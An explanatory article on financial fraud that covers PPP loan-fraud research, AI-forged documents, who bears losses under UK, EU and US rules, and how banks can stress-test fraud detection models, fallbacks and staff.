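Each of these flags can have an innocent explanation. Two sisters may run separate businesses from one house, or two databases may spell a company's name differently. The researchers therefore checked whether the flags coincided with other evidence of fraud. The programme counted each worker's pay only up to $100,000 a year, so anyone inventing a payroll had a reason to claim exactly that amount per worker. Flags were sharply more common at that figure, especially among fintech loans. In some counties, lenders had also made more loans to an industry than the census counted businesses in it. In a random sample of 150,000 loans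 to individuals, fintech borrowers were more than 3.5 times as likely to have a felony record.

Their 2021 draft counted 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, published later by the McCombs School of Business at the researchers' own university, gives a lower figure of 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, with a rate of 23% among fintechs. These totals cover loans with warning signs, not proven fraud, and exclude loans to fraudsters who registered a company and kept the figures consistent. Griffin owns a firm that consults on financial fraud, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

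The main dispute is over who was to blame for the fraud. The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure* argues that the programme's design removed lenders' incentive to review risks carefully, because they would get their money regardless. This explains why fraud was high overall, but not why it varied so much between lenders under the same rules. At two large fintechs, more than 45% of loans had a red flag. Square and Intuit, also technology companies, had some of the lowest rates of any lender, KTVZ reported. Both already sold payment or accounting software to small businesses, so they may have known more about their applicants.

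Some lenders also kept lending to borrowers with warning signs. In the 2023 published version of their study, Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious lending by fintechs in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the programme. Lenders often made second loans to borrowers whose first loan had looked suspicious, even though they could have run several of the study's checks on their own applicants at the time. The three largest fintech lenders each received more than $900 million in fees.

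### Forged documents and invented people

When an identity service or account-data provider is down, asking applicants for documents instead gives less protection than it used to. With generative AI, someone with no design skills can now produce a payslip, a bank statement and an employer's letter that all agree with each other. A model that learned to spot forgeries from clumsy editing may give these a low fraud score, because its training data contained nothing like them. Asking for more documents adds little protection, since a third forgery is no harder to make than the first.

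Records that the lender fetches itself are harder to fake than documents the applicant supplies. A fraudster can forge a payslip showing a salary of £2,400 a month, but the forgery doesn't put two years of wages into a bank account. Software can generate a face and a passport photo for an invented 45-year-old in seconds, but a credit file with 20 years of repayments takes 20 years to build. If a 45-year-old applicant's file is only three months old, the lender should ask why. An honest recent immigrant may have an equally short file, so it justifies an extra check but not an automatic refusal.

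Large-scale fraud also leaves patterns that no single application shows. Wilson and Kacer point out that an organised group can submit dozens of applications through an automated system, which would be impractical in a branch. Griffin and colleagues looked for such groups by searching for loans from the same lender and county with suspiciously similar amounts, job numbers and industries. A lender can run a similar search on its own applications without outside data. For example, it could hold the money if 40 applicants in one day name the same small employer, or if several loans are due to go to the same account.

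AI makes it easy to vary the names, employers and amounts, so this search will probably catch fewer groups over time. But every loan needs an account to receive the money, and accounts are harder to produce than documents. The lender can refuse to pay into any account unless another bank confirms it is in the applicant's name. That won't stop a thief who has opened an account in the victim's name, but it makes each extra application harder. If the service that confirms account names is also down, the lender should delay payments to new customers until it is back.

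## Who pays for wrongly approved transactions

When a loan is fraudulent, the lender or whoever guaranteed the loan usually takes the loss. A fraudulent payment can cost the customer, the customer's bank, the shop or the bank that received the money. Who pays depends mainly on whether the customer agreed to the payment.

In 2025 criminals stole £1.28 billion from British bank customers in 4.06 million cases, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The £1.28 billion includes money that banks later recovered.

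| Kind of fraud | Losses, 2025 | Average case | Can the bank get the money back? | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | £594.9m | £158 | Often, from the shop | Issuing bank or shop |
| Transfers the customer never made | £104.4m | £2,770 | Only what the thief hasn't moved | Customer's bank |
| Transfers victims make themselves | £576.4m | £2,320 | Only what the thief hasn't moved | In the UK, both banks |
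| Card accounts opened in a stolen name | £16.1m | £760 | Rarely | Lender |

The last row is also part of the card total. None of these figures includes loans.

British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, meaning payments the customer never agreed to. They blocked about £4.6 million a day, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. If every check had failed on an average day, such losses would have risen from about £1.9 million to £6.5 million, even without any extra attacks.

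### Card payments

Card payments are the easiest to undo. The money moves between the banks after the approval, and network rules let the issuing bank reverse a payment through a chargeback, usually for up to 120 days. The issuing bank refunds the cardholder and sends the payment back through the network, and the merchant's bank takes the money from the merchant. The merchant can contest the chargeback with evidence, and the network settles any remaining dispute.

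The network's rules assign the loss largely according to how the buyer proved their identity. The issuing bank usually pays if the customer confirmed the payment in the bank's app or with a code, or if a shop's terminal read a genuine chip. The merchant usually pays if a thief typed a stolen number into a website and nobody asked for further proof. The shop that sold the €60 shoes could therefore lose both the shoes and the money, even though the bank approved the payment. When an issuing bank's fraud model fails, shops may bear part of the loss.

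Cardholders rarely pay. British banks refund almost all cases, and American law limits a cardholder's liability for a stolen credit card to $50.

### Transfers the customer never made

A thief who gets into someone's online banking can move the money through several accounts within minutes. Under EU and British law, the customer's bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, even though it can only ask the receiving bank to return whatever is left.

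On 15 October 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Payment services* (2026) that this deadline applies even if the bank thinks the customer was grossly negligent. A customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online had followed a link from a supposed buyer and typed her login details into a copy of the bank's website. The thief took about €700, and the bank refused to refund it. The court held that a bank must pay first and can then claim the money back if it proves gross negligence. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

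New EU rules will partly reverse this. The final compromise text (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) gives a bank 15 business days to investigate if it has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence. The Council, which represents the governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026), so probably from late 2028.

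In the United States, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. Someone who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, and someone who takes longer can lose up to $500. A customer who doesn't report a fraudulent transfer on a statement within 60 days can lose everything the thief takes after that. The bank has 10 business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 days if it credits the money provisionally.

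### Transfers victims make themselves

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades a customer to send money. The customer has passed every identity check, and the law in most countries treats the payment as valid.

Britain is an exception. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund people tricked into sending money between British accounts, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending bank refunds the victim, and the receiving bank reimburses it for half. Banks can deduct up to £100 from each claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but they can do neither if a customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The deduction matters for small frauds because a victim who lost £150 might get back only £50. The most common cases in a regulator's survey were purchase scams under £200.

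Before the rule, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on their bank. Payment Expert (2026) reports that 60% of the money was refunded overall, with a gap of 61 percentage points between the best and worst of the 14 largest banking groups. By 31 March 2026, banks had returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). But the rule covered only 301,500 of the 438,300 claims. Some of the rest were ordinary disputes with traders. Across all claims, the refund rate rose from 54% to 65%, according to the regulator's summary of an independent evaluation.

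The evidence that the rule has reduced fraud is much weaker than the evidence that more victims get their money back. The regulator announced that payment fraud had fallen by £73 million, but UK Finance's figures show losses from this kind of fraud rising by 19% in 2025. UK Finance objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims discover late. Victims of romance scams, for example, make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise. But UK Finance records a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, so some of its 2025 losses came from scams that began before the rule.

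Some evidence goes against critics' fear that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Banks have rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care, although that share also depends on how strictly banks judge customers. In a survey of more than 1,500 adults reported in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant.

The new EU rules are narrower. They require a refund when a criminal poses as the victim's own bank, using a phone number, email address or other channel that appears to belong to it. The victim must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. Someone who sends money to a fake investment adviser has no such right to a refund. In Britain, scams in which criminals posed as a bank or the police cost £55.5 million in 2025, less than a tenth of all losses from payments people were tricked into making, so a British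 version of the EU rule would not cover most of those losses.

In Ireland, which has no equivalent of the British scheme, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Customers who sent the money themselves also generally have no right to a refund under American law, but a transfer counts as unauthorised if a thief made it with a password obtained by tricking the customer.

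### Fraudulent loans

A fraudster can empty the account on the same day the loan is paid into it, and the lender has no network through which it can reverse the payment. The lender can ask the receiving bank to freeze what remains and try to recover the rest from the borrower, if the borrower exists. It bears any loss it can't recover unless someone has guaranteed the loan, as governments did during the pandemic.

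When a thief takes out a loan in someone else's name, the victim doesn't owe the debt but may have to prove that the loan was fraudulent. Meanwhile, the loan can stay on their credit file, and another lender may refuse them a mortgage because of it. American credit bureaus must block such an entry within four business days of receiving an identity theft report and the other required documents.

### When the fraud check was down

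A broken fraud model does not reduce a bank's duty to refund unauthorised payments. Current EU and British law excuses a bank from this duty only in abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, whose effects it could not have avoided. A national blackout might qualify, but a bug in the bank's own update almost certainly wouldn't. American law excuses banks for some payments that fail to go out because of a technical malfunction, but has no similar exception for unauthorised transfers that go through.

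The new EU rules go further and make a bank liable for the customer's loss if it skips fraud monitoring. The customer's bank must monitor each payment before executing it, and the receiving bank must do so before releasing the money. If the customer's bank can't show that both banks did this, it must refund the payment, and it can then claim from the other bank if that one was at fault. A bank will therefore need a record of the monitoring for every payment, not just a report that the system was running that day. The exception for abnormal circumstances doesn't cover the monitoring duty, because it applies only to two other chapters of the regulation.

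Taken together, these provisions would probably have the following effects in an outage:

| What the bank does | Likely result under the new EU rules |
|---|---|
| Approves the payment with no check | It refunds the customer if the payment was fraudulent |
| Uses a fallback model | It depends on whether the fallback counts as monitoring |
| Flags the payment but lets it through unreviewed | It refunds the customer if it had objective reasons to suspect fraud |
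| Refuses the payment because the check is down | It may break its duty to carry out valid payments |

Fallback models are the hardest case. The monitoring must use past payments and account access, and must consider at least stolen login details, the payment amount, known kinds of fraud, signs of malware and unusual use of a device the bank supplied. A limit on the payment amount would not be enough by itself. A small built-in model that has lost the device data might not be enough either, and courts or regulators will have to decide how much data can be missing.

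Banks can't refuse every payment during an outage, because they need objective reasons to suspect fraud before refusing a valid payment, and the payment being unusual is not enough. But the exception for abnormal circumstances covers failures to carry out payments, so the rules seem to favour refusing over approving when the cause of the outage was beyond the bank's control. For an ordinary transfer, the bank can also wait until the end of the next business day, which gives it time to repair the model, but an instant transfer has a limit of 10 seconds.

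The British scheme splits the refund equally between the two banks, whichever one failed. If a sending bank's fraud check is down and it lets through a £10,000 scam, it pays about £5,000 and the receiving bank pays the rest. The sending bank therefore has less incentive to keep its check running than under the EU rules, which let a bank recover its loss from the bank at fault.

A bank that ignores a high fraud score may have to bear the loss itself. In the American case *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves had sent about $589,000 from a construction company's account in six transfers. The bank's software gave the transfers very high risk scores, but nobody at the bank acted on them. American law lets a bank pass such a loss to a business customer only if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. The appeals court found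 that the bank's procedure was not commercially reasonable. By the same logic, a bank that skips an agreed procedure during an outage would struggle to make the customer pay.

If a bank stops requiring strong authentication during an outage, such as a password plus confirmation in its app, the new EU rules make it bear the whole loss unless the customer committed the fraud. A bank whose warning system is down will also find it harder to prove that the customer was grossly negligent, because one factor is whether the bank gave the customer clear and specific warnings.

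### What a failure costs the bank

Refunds may be a small part of what a bank pays for wrongly approved transactions. Attackers took £2.26 million from Tesco Bank in 2016, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £16.4 million, more than seven times as much. According to *FCA fines Tesco Bank £16.4m for failures in 2016 cyber attack*, the regulator started from £33.6 million and took off 30% because the bank had cooperated, compensated its customers and stopped many of the payments. It then took 30% off the remainder because the bank settled early.

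Such a fine changes which safeguards are worth buying. Suppose a duplicate check would prevent an attack like this one, and the bank expects one such attack every 100 years. If the bank counts only its own net loss of £700,000, it should pay up to £7,000 a year for the check. Including the fine raises the limit to £171,000 a year, but a bank that thinks a fine unlikely will spend less.

Every case also takes staff time. If handling a card fraud cost £40 (an invented figure), that would add a quarter to the average loss of £158. The bank may have to compensate customers who lost no money, as PayPal did in Germany in 2025. Some customers also leave. About 80,000 moved their accounts away from TSB in 2018, the year of its outage.

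Fraud can also affect how much capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, a bank must hold. The international Basel standards set a charge *B* for operational risk, based on the bank's income, and multiply it by

ln(e − 1 + (15*A* / *B*)^0.8)

where *A* is the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. Suppose 15*A* equals *B*, so that the multiplier is 1. One extra loss of £10 million raises *A* by £1 million and the required capital by about £4.4 million, for as long as the loss stays in the average. However, the EU has fixed the multiplier at 1, and Britain will do the same in rules due in January 2027. There a fraud loss doesn't raise this charge automatically, though supervisors can still demand more capital from a bank with weak controls.

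Fraudulent loans often escape the calculation altogether, because banks that count them as credit losses leave them out of *A*.

### What it costs customers

A full refund can still arrive too late. Suppose a customer loses £1,200 in a fraudulent transfer on the 28th and rent is due on the 1st. If the customer didn't make the transfer, the refund should arrive by the next business day, in time for the rent. If a scammer persuaded the customer to make it, the refund may take longer. British banks close 82% of these claims within five business days and 98% within 35, so some victims wait seven weeks or more. The new EU rules allow 15 business days, or three weeks.

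EU rules require the bank to restore the account as if the unauthorised payment had never happened, which includes refunding lost interest and overdraft charges. Compensation for further losses, such as a landlord's late fee or a missed insurance payment, depends on the law that governs the customer's contract.

Victims also spend time changing passwords, filing police reports and explaining what happened. UK Finance points out that a refund doesn't remove the psychological harm. This may be especially true of romance scams, where the victim also loses what they thought was a relationship. Loss statistics count a €700 theft the same whether the victim had €800 or €80,000.

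### Refused payments and frozen accounts

Nobody publishes a comparable national total for genuine payments that banks wrongly refuse, although the numbers can be much larger. In the earlier example with a million payments, moving from the middle to the low threshold catches 100 more frauds but flags 7,992 more genuine payments. At the average card fraud of £158, this prevents £15,800 of losses, or about £2 for each extra genuine payment flagged. If a false decline does more than about £2 of harm, the low threshold is a mistake. For transfers that customers are tricked into making, where the average loss is £2,320, the equivalent figure is about £29.

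Liability rules make banks more likely to choose the stricter threshold. A bank has to refund most fraud, but usually pays nothing to a customer whose card it wrongly declined. The customer pays for the missed train or cancelled hotel booking, and the shop loses the sale. More generous refund rules can therefore increase false declines even if the fraud model stays the same.

Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after the order if they reasonably suspect fraud, but they must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes. A bank would therefore have to pay a customer's late fee, but not the loss from a house sale that fell through.

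A frozen account does more harm than one refused payment, because the customer can't spend their wages or pay bills. The customer may not learn why, since laws against money laundering can forbid the bank from revealing that it has reported a suspicion. A wrong flag can also affect the customer at other banks. The new EU rules require banks to share data on suspected fraudsters, but forbid them from closing an account because of another bank's warning without making their own assessment.

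The EU rules also require a bank that blocks a card or other means of payment to review the block within two business days. Customers must be able to ask for the block to be removed at any time, but the bank needs to provide human help only during business hours. A customer whose card is blocked on Friday evening could therefore be unable to use it until Tuesday. If an outage has filled the review queue, staff may struggle to meet even that deadline.

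A bank that tightens its checks in a crisis can reduce this harm by holding only the suspicious payment, so that the customer can still receive wages and pay rent. If a thief controls the account, the bank may have to freeze all of it. The bank can then let the customer withdraw a small amount of cash in a branch after showing identification, a check that doesn't depend on the fraud model.

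## Stress tests for fraud detection systems

A bank can estimate these costs in advance with a stress test. It exposes its fraud detection to crisis conditions, then counts the fraud that gets through and the customers it turns away. Most published scores for fraud models instead come from tests on samples of past payments, mostly from ordinary days.

### Why an average score hides a crisis

Suppose a model catches 80% of fraud all year, except for four hours when it catches 10%. If fraud is steady, its recall for the year is 79.97%. Even if criminals attempt 70 times the usual fraud during those four hours, recall for the year is about 78%.

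The choice of test payments can also hide problems. If researchers set aside a random tenth of a year's payments for testing, a fraud method that criminals used for only a fortnight will appear in both the training data and the test data. The model's score then includes fraud that it would have missed when the method was new. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists training on data from after the test period as one of two biases that invalidate a large share of published detection results.

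The choice of metric also matters. In the Pix simulator, Zeimarani and colleagues removed the national directory's counts of the payments each receiving account had handled. AUC, the chance that a fraud scores higher than a genuine transfer, rose from 94% to 99%, but the share of stolen money that the system flagged or blocked in time fell from 88% to 43%. AUC covers every pair of a fraud and a genuine transfer, and most genuine transfers score far below the threshold. The bank acts only on the highest scores, where the ranking had got worse.

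### Building a test plan

The bank needs a baseline, such as a past month whose labels have had at least 120 days to arrive. It should send those payments through the whole system, not only the model, because the fallbacks, rules and review queue also affect the outcome. It should also set a limit before the test starts, for example no more than £500,000 of fraud in any four-hour scenario, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

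| Step | What the bank changes | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove data | Blanks each feature group, then every group from one provider | Recall, and whether the fallback model takes over |
| Delay data | Uses values that are an hour, 12 hours and a day old | Whether the alarm for old data goes off |
| Corrupt data | Sends amounts in cents, or swaps device data between customers | Whether any check notices |
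| Slow the model | Adds 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds to each answer, then stops answering | Share of payments that get a score in time |
| Multiply volume | Doubles traffic, raises it tenfold, then returns to normal | Whether the system recovers |
| Multiply fraud | Uses 4, 10 and 70 times the normal number of frauds | Money lost and length of the review queue |
| Combine | Makes several of these changes at once | Losses beyond the sum of the separate tests |

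The data faults in a test should resemble real ones. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain how to reproduce six common faults on old data with known labels. For a failed lookup, they blank every feature from the affected table. For a missed daily update, they replace each value with the older one the system would have used. For a late feed, they cut off each history some minutes before the prediction and recalculate the totals. The other three faults are a single missing field, a changed rule for converting source data into features, and a new software version that handles only some of the records.

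A bank that tests its fraud model only with missing values won't find the problems caused by late data. If a thief makes ten purchases in 15 minutes and the count of recent payments runs 20 minutes late, the model receives a count of zero for each purchase.

Leest and colleagues also warn against confusing a data fault with a change in customers. In their example, a model predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a failed lookup fills the records with zeros. A common way to estimate a model's performance on current data is to give more weight to old records that look like the current ones. This method estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to within 0.01 when listeners had changed, but was wrong by 0.16 when a lookup had failed. A bank would make a similar mistake if it used its results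 on new customers, who have no payment history because they have just joined, to judge the effect of losing payment histories. The study simulated faults in real datasets, none of which concerned payment fraud.

In a load test, the program that sends test payments must keep to its schedule even when answers are late. If it waits for each answer before sending the next payment, a slow server receives fewer payments and the test hides the overload. Copying payments to raise the volume can also distort the results, because ten copies of one purchase look like a thief's burst of spending. The copies need separate customers with their own histories. The test should continue after traffic returns to normal, since a flood of retried requests can keep a server overloaded long after the surge.

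Copying known frauds 70 times tests the review queue and the budget but not the model, because the model gives every copy the same score. To simulate a new kind of fraud, a bank can leave one type, such as account takeovers, out of the training data and measure how many cases of that type the model catches.

Zeimarani and colleagues increased fraud fivefold in their simulator but kept the same six analysts and alert limits. Each rule for handling alerts then stopped 9% to 16% of the stolen money before it left the victim's bank, compared with 32% to 57% for the three main rules at normal fraud levels. The model still ranked frauds well, so testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

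A stress test should also count the genuine customers the system refuses. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the scores, many transfers reached the maximum score and one rule blocked them all, including about 423,000 genuine transfers in 20 simulated days. Fraud losses and harm to customers together came to 7.8 times the amount thieves were trying to steal, so approving every transfer would have been much better.

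Six changes that can each be on or off give 63 combinations, which is a lot to run at several strengths each. A bank can start by combining changes that share a cause, such as a failed provider and the extra traffic from retries, or a publicised outage and a wave of fraud.

With so many tests, some surprising results will be due to chance. For example, when Zeimarani and colleagues cut the simulated team from six analysts to four, a rule that raises fewer alerts when the queue is long beat, in ten runs, a fixed rule that normally does better. Before running ten new simulations, they decided what would count as confirmation. The new runs did not confirm the reversal.

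### What four hours without scores would cost

A bank can more easily compare a scenario with the price of a safeguard if it estimates what the scenario would cost. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, 0.1% of them fraudulent, and loses an average of £200 on each fraud it approves. If it loses all scoring for four hours and approves everything, it lets through about 166,700 payments and exposes itself to about £33,000 of fraud.

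| Four hours | Normal fraud (0.1%) | 70 times the fraud (7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted frauds | 167 | 11,667 |
| Loss with no scoring | £33,000 | £2.3 million |
| Loss with a fallback that has 40% recall | £20,000 | £1.4 million |
| Loss with the main model at 80% recall | £7,000 | £470,000 |

Testing a loss of scores and a fraud surge separately would badly underestimate the loss when they happen together. Losing the scores on a normal day costs £33,000, and a surge with the main model working costs £470,000, which adds up to about £500,000. When both happen at once, the loss is £2.3 million.

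The fallback saves about £930,000 in the surge, but the bank still loses £1.4 million. Refusing every payment would cost more, at £1.55 million, because the bank would turn away 155,000 genuine payments and each false decline costs £10. A bank that wants to keep the loss below £500,000 needs a further measure, such as a value limit or extra identity checks.

During the surge, the bank loses about £583,000 an hour with no scores and £350,000 an hour with the fallback. Each ten-minute delay in noticing the failure and switching to the fallback therefore costs about £39,000.

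The results depend heavily on the assumptions. TSB's fraud was 70 times normal only at its peak, for one kind of attack, and averaged about six times normal over 39 days. At that average, the loss in this scenario would be £200,000. But outages often happen when systems are busy. If the four busiest hours carried 30% of the day's payments and fraud, the loss on a normal day would rise from £33,000 to £60,000. It is therefore better to run the calculation with several values than with one.

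### Testing on later periods

The simplest improvement on a random test set is to train a model on payments up to a certain date and test it on later ones. *Drift Happens* (2026) extends this to a grid, with a row for each training cutoff and a column for each test period. Each row shows how quickly a model gets worse as its training data ages, and so how often the bank should retrain it.

A stress test must also account for the delay before labels arrive. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests loan models year by year from 2010 to 2018. In one version, the model for 2015 learns from loans issued between 2012 and 2014. But a lender in January 2015 would not yet have known the outcomes of many 2014 loans, so a test like this can use information that was not yet available.

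The model that performs best at first may not perform best on later data. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) compared XGBoost with an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, on the IEEE-CIS online payments. XGBoost's AUC fell by only 0.0017 on later data, to 0.9004, while the LSTM's fell by 0.0626, to 0.8579. These figures imply that the LSTM was ahead before the time-ordered test, at about 0.92 against 0.90. The paper suggests a minimum AUC of 0.85 on later data as a starting point for banks. It based this threshold on the LSTM's result, so the LSTM would pass despite its larger decline.

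Testing a model on a later period is a stress test only if something went wrong during that period. XGBoost's steady result is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a crisis, because the data changed little. Solozobov found that the stability index for the inputs stayed below 0.07 throughout the IEEE-CIS data. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found no statistically significant drop in performance for a random forest, another model made of decision trees, on later fraud data in which the relation between features and fraud appeared stable.

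A model's score can fall in a later period because fraud has become rarer, even if the model is no worse. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) found that F1 for detecting Bitcoin fraud fell sharply when the share of illicit transactions dropped from about 14% to under 2%, and that changes in the features explained little of the fall. A model that always catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 2% of genuine transactions has an F1 of 0.83 when 14% of transactions are fraudulent, but 0.58 when 2% are. A bank should therefore compare periods using recall at the same false-alarm rate, or AUC, neither of which depends on how common fraud is. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), average precision fell from 0.925 to 0.537 in a later period with less fraud. AUC also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853, so that model had become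 worse at ranking transactions.

### Replaying real attacks and outages

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) replayed nine weeks of real payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in time order. Each week, the systems could learn only from labels at least two weeks old. Eight of the weeks averaged 72 confirmed frauds, but the other had 235, mostly because of a coordinated attack using small payments.

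A regularly retrained gradient-boosted tree model caught only 9 percentage points more of this attack than one that was never retrained, because the attack was newer than the latest labels. The researchers' own system, which uses a language model to compare each payment with the customer's recent ones and adds rules drawn from past mistakes, caught 42 points more than the model that was never retrained.

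The evidence is unusually realistic but has gaps. Tan and colleagues publish only differences, so a gain of 42 points could mean a rise from 10% to 52% or from 50% to 92%. They kept all the frauds but only some of the genuine payments, which makes precision look higher than it would be in live use. Their best system took an average of 1.45 seconds per payment, far longer than the 200 milliseconds that Mestre and colleagues give for a card payment. The attack roughly tripled weekly fraud, far less than the 70-fold rise at TSB.

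To replay an outage, a bank needs a record of what its systems received at the time, including blanks and late arrivals. If it uses archived data that has since been corrected, the test will not reproduce the outage. A replay is the best way to check whether a new safeguard would have helped in a known incident, but it cannot show how customers and criminals would have reacted to different decisions. If the new system refuses a thief's first payment, the replay still contains the next 20, although the thief might have given up or changed method.

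Published tests rarely combine a fraud attack with missing data or model outputs. *InterFuse* replayed real payments at Ant International and removed model outputs, but did not add an attack. The test by Tan and colleagues included a real attack but did not simulate data loss.

### Breaking parts on purpose

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately causing failures in a live system to see whether it copes. Engineers at Netflix popularised it with tools called the Simian Army (*ReliabilityBench*, 2026). *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) notes that existing tools can run such experiments automatically, but that people still have to plan them and fix the problems they reveal. The paper proposes using language models for those tasks too.

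A bank can do most of this testing on a copy of its system, without affecting customers. But a copy is rarely identical to the live system, and differences in capacity or settings cause some outages. TSB's main faults, for example, involved configuration and capacity. A small live test can find such differences while affecting few payments. If the bank with a million payments a day cuts off device data for 1% of payments for ten minutes, the test affects about 69 payments, of which fewer than 0.1 on average are fraudulent.

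That test can prove the switch to the fallback model works, but it cannot measure recall, because it would probably include no fraud. For a useful estimate, the bank needs about 100 frauds, which means about 100,000 payments, or ten days at 1% of traffic. If the fallback catches 65 of the 100 frauds and the main model would have caught 80, the test costs about £3,000 in extra fraud losses. The estimate could still easily be off by five percentage points, and it would apply only to ordinary fraud.

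### Running a new model silently

A new model can score live payments in the background while the old one still makes the decisions. Tax and colleagues recommend this, along with trying a new model on a small group of users first and keeping a quick way to return to the old one. Background scoring reveals missing inputs, slow responses and odd scores under real traffic, and it puts no customer at risk as long as it does not slow the old model.

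Comparing a new model with the one in use can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose the old model catches 80 of 100 frauds, and the new one would catch 70 of those 80 and 10 of the 20 that the old one missed. Both would catch 80, but the bank hears from the victims of the 20 missed frauds and sees that the new model would have stopped half of them. It may never learn that the ten payments only the old model blocked were fraudulent. To compare the models fairly, the bank has to ask customers about the payments it blocked.

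A model tested silently makes no decisions, so criminals adapt to it only after it takes over, and its recall can then fall.

### Rehearsing staff

The Tesco Bank alarm took 21 hours to reach someone who could change the rules, and no test of a model would have exposed that delay. A rehearsal should start without warning at an awkward time, such as a Saturday night, and measure how long it takes for an alarm to go off, for the right person to answer, and for the emergency setting to take effect. The bank can add fake alerts to the review queue to see what analysts do when it fills up.

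The number of analysts is worth testing as well as their speed. In the simulator, halving the team left 77% of the fixed rule's alerts to expire unread, and the share of stolen money that the rule stopped in time fell from 57% to 24%. With the rule that raises fewer alerts when the queue is long, that share fell only from 52% to 40%. These results assume a review time of about six minutes per case, which a rehearsal could replace with a measured one.

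Rehearsals can reveal wrong phone numbers, missing permissions and unclear instructions. They are less useful for predicting how staff will work when they are tired, more than three weeks into a crisis, which is when TSB's fraud peaked.

### ChequeMark

*ChequeMark* (August 2026) is unusual in testing both changed fraud patterns and software faults. Staff at the Royal Bank of Canada built it to score business customers who deposit cheques after hours. The bank lets these customers use the money the next business day, although a domestic cheque can take up to five business days to clear.

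The system is an ensemble that takes a weighted average of the scores from an isolation forest that detects unusual customers, a graph model based on who pays whom, and XGBoost. The developers tested it on 3,418 customers, 88 of them fraudulent, and flagged the 3% with the highest scores. They then repeated the test with a different mix of customers, in which the share with accounts less than 18 months old rose from 5.6% to 20.7% while the share of fraudulent customers stayed at 2.57%.

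| | Frauds caught, ordinary mix | Frauds caught, more new accounts | F1, more new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three models | 82 or 83 of 88 | 80 of 88 | 83.77% |
| XGBoost alone | 83 | 79 | 82.72% |
| Isolation forest alone | 14 | 21 | 21.99% |
| Graph model alone | 15 | 16 | 16.75% |

The first entry is uncertain because the ensemble's published precision and recall fit 83 frauds, while its F1 and false-alarm rate fit 82. Either way, its advantage after the shift is one fraudulent customer out of 88. Chance alone would typically move either count by two or three, so this is no real evidence that the ensemble is more robust than XGBoost. The isolation forest caught more frauds after the shift, as its developers hoped, but still missed three quarters of the frauds.

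The data was entirely synthetic. The developers acknowledge that tree models can learn the rules that generated it, and they treat the scores as upper bounds. They split the customers at random rather than by date. They also set the weights of the three models using the ordinary test set, which may inflate the ensemble's scores on that set. The shift is mild compared with a crisis, because it changes one customer characteristic but not the amount of fraud.

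In software tests, the service handled up to 50 groups of customers at once, usually taking 2 to 3 seconds for each group. When its store of recent data was unavailable, it queried the main database instead. This added an estimated 1 to 2 seconds, but the service still met its 10-second limit. It saved its progress after every 1,000 customers so that it could resume after a crash.

These tests show that the service keeps producing scores, but they do not measure whether the scores remain good. The paper does not report how many frauds the service catches when it fills in missing histories with zeros. The developers could find out by blanking the histories of the same 3,418 customers and recounting the frauds caught.

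### What a clean record proves

Suppose a bank rehearses the switch to its fallback model 60 times and it works every time. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the switch fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

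After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is approximately 3/*n*. This comes from taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound, 3/*n* | Time needed at one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% (exactly 26%) | 10 months |
| 60 | 5% | 5 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
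| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

A switch that fails one time in 20 could still pass 60 rehearsals in a row. To show that it fails less than one time in 100, the bank would need 300 successes in a row, or almost six years of weekly tests. Automated tests can reach that number quickly, but only for the faults they simulate.

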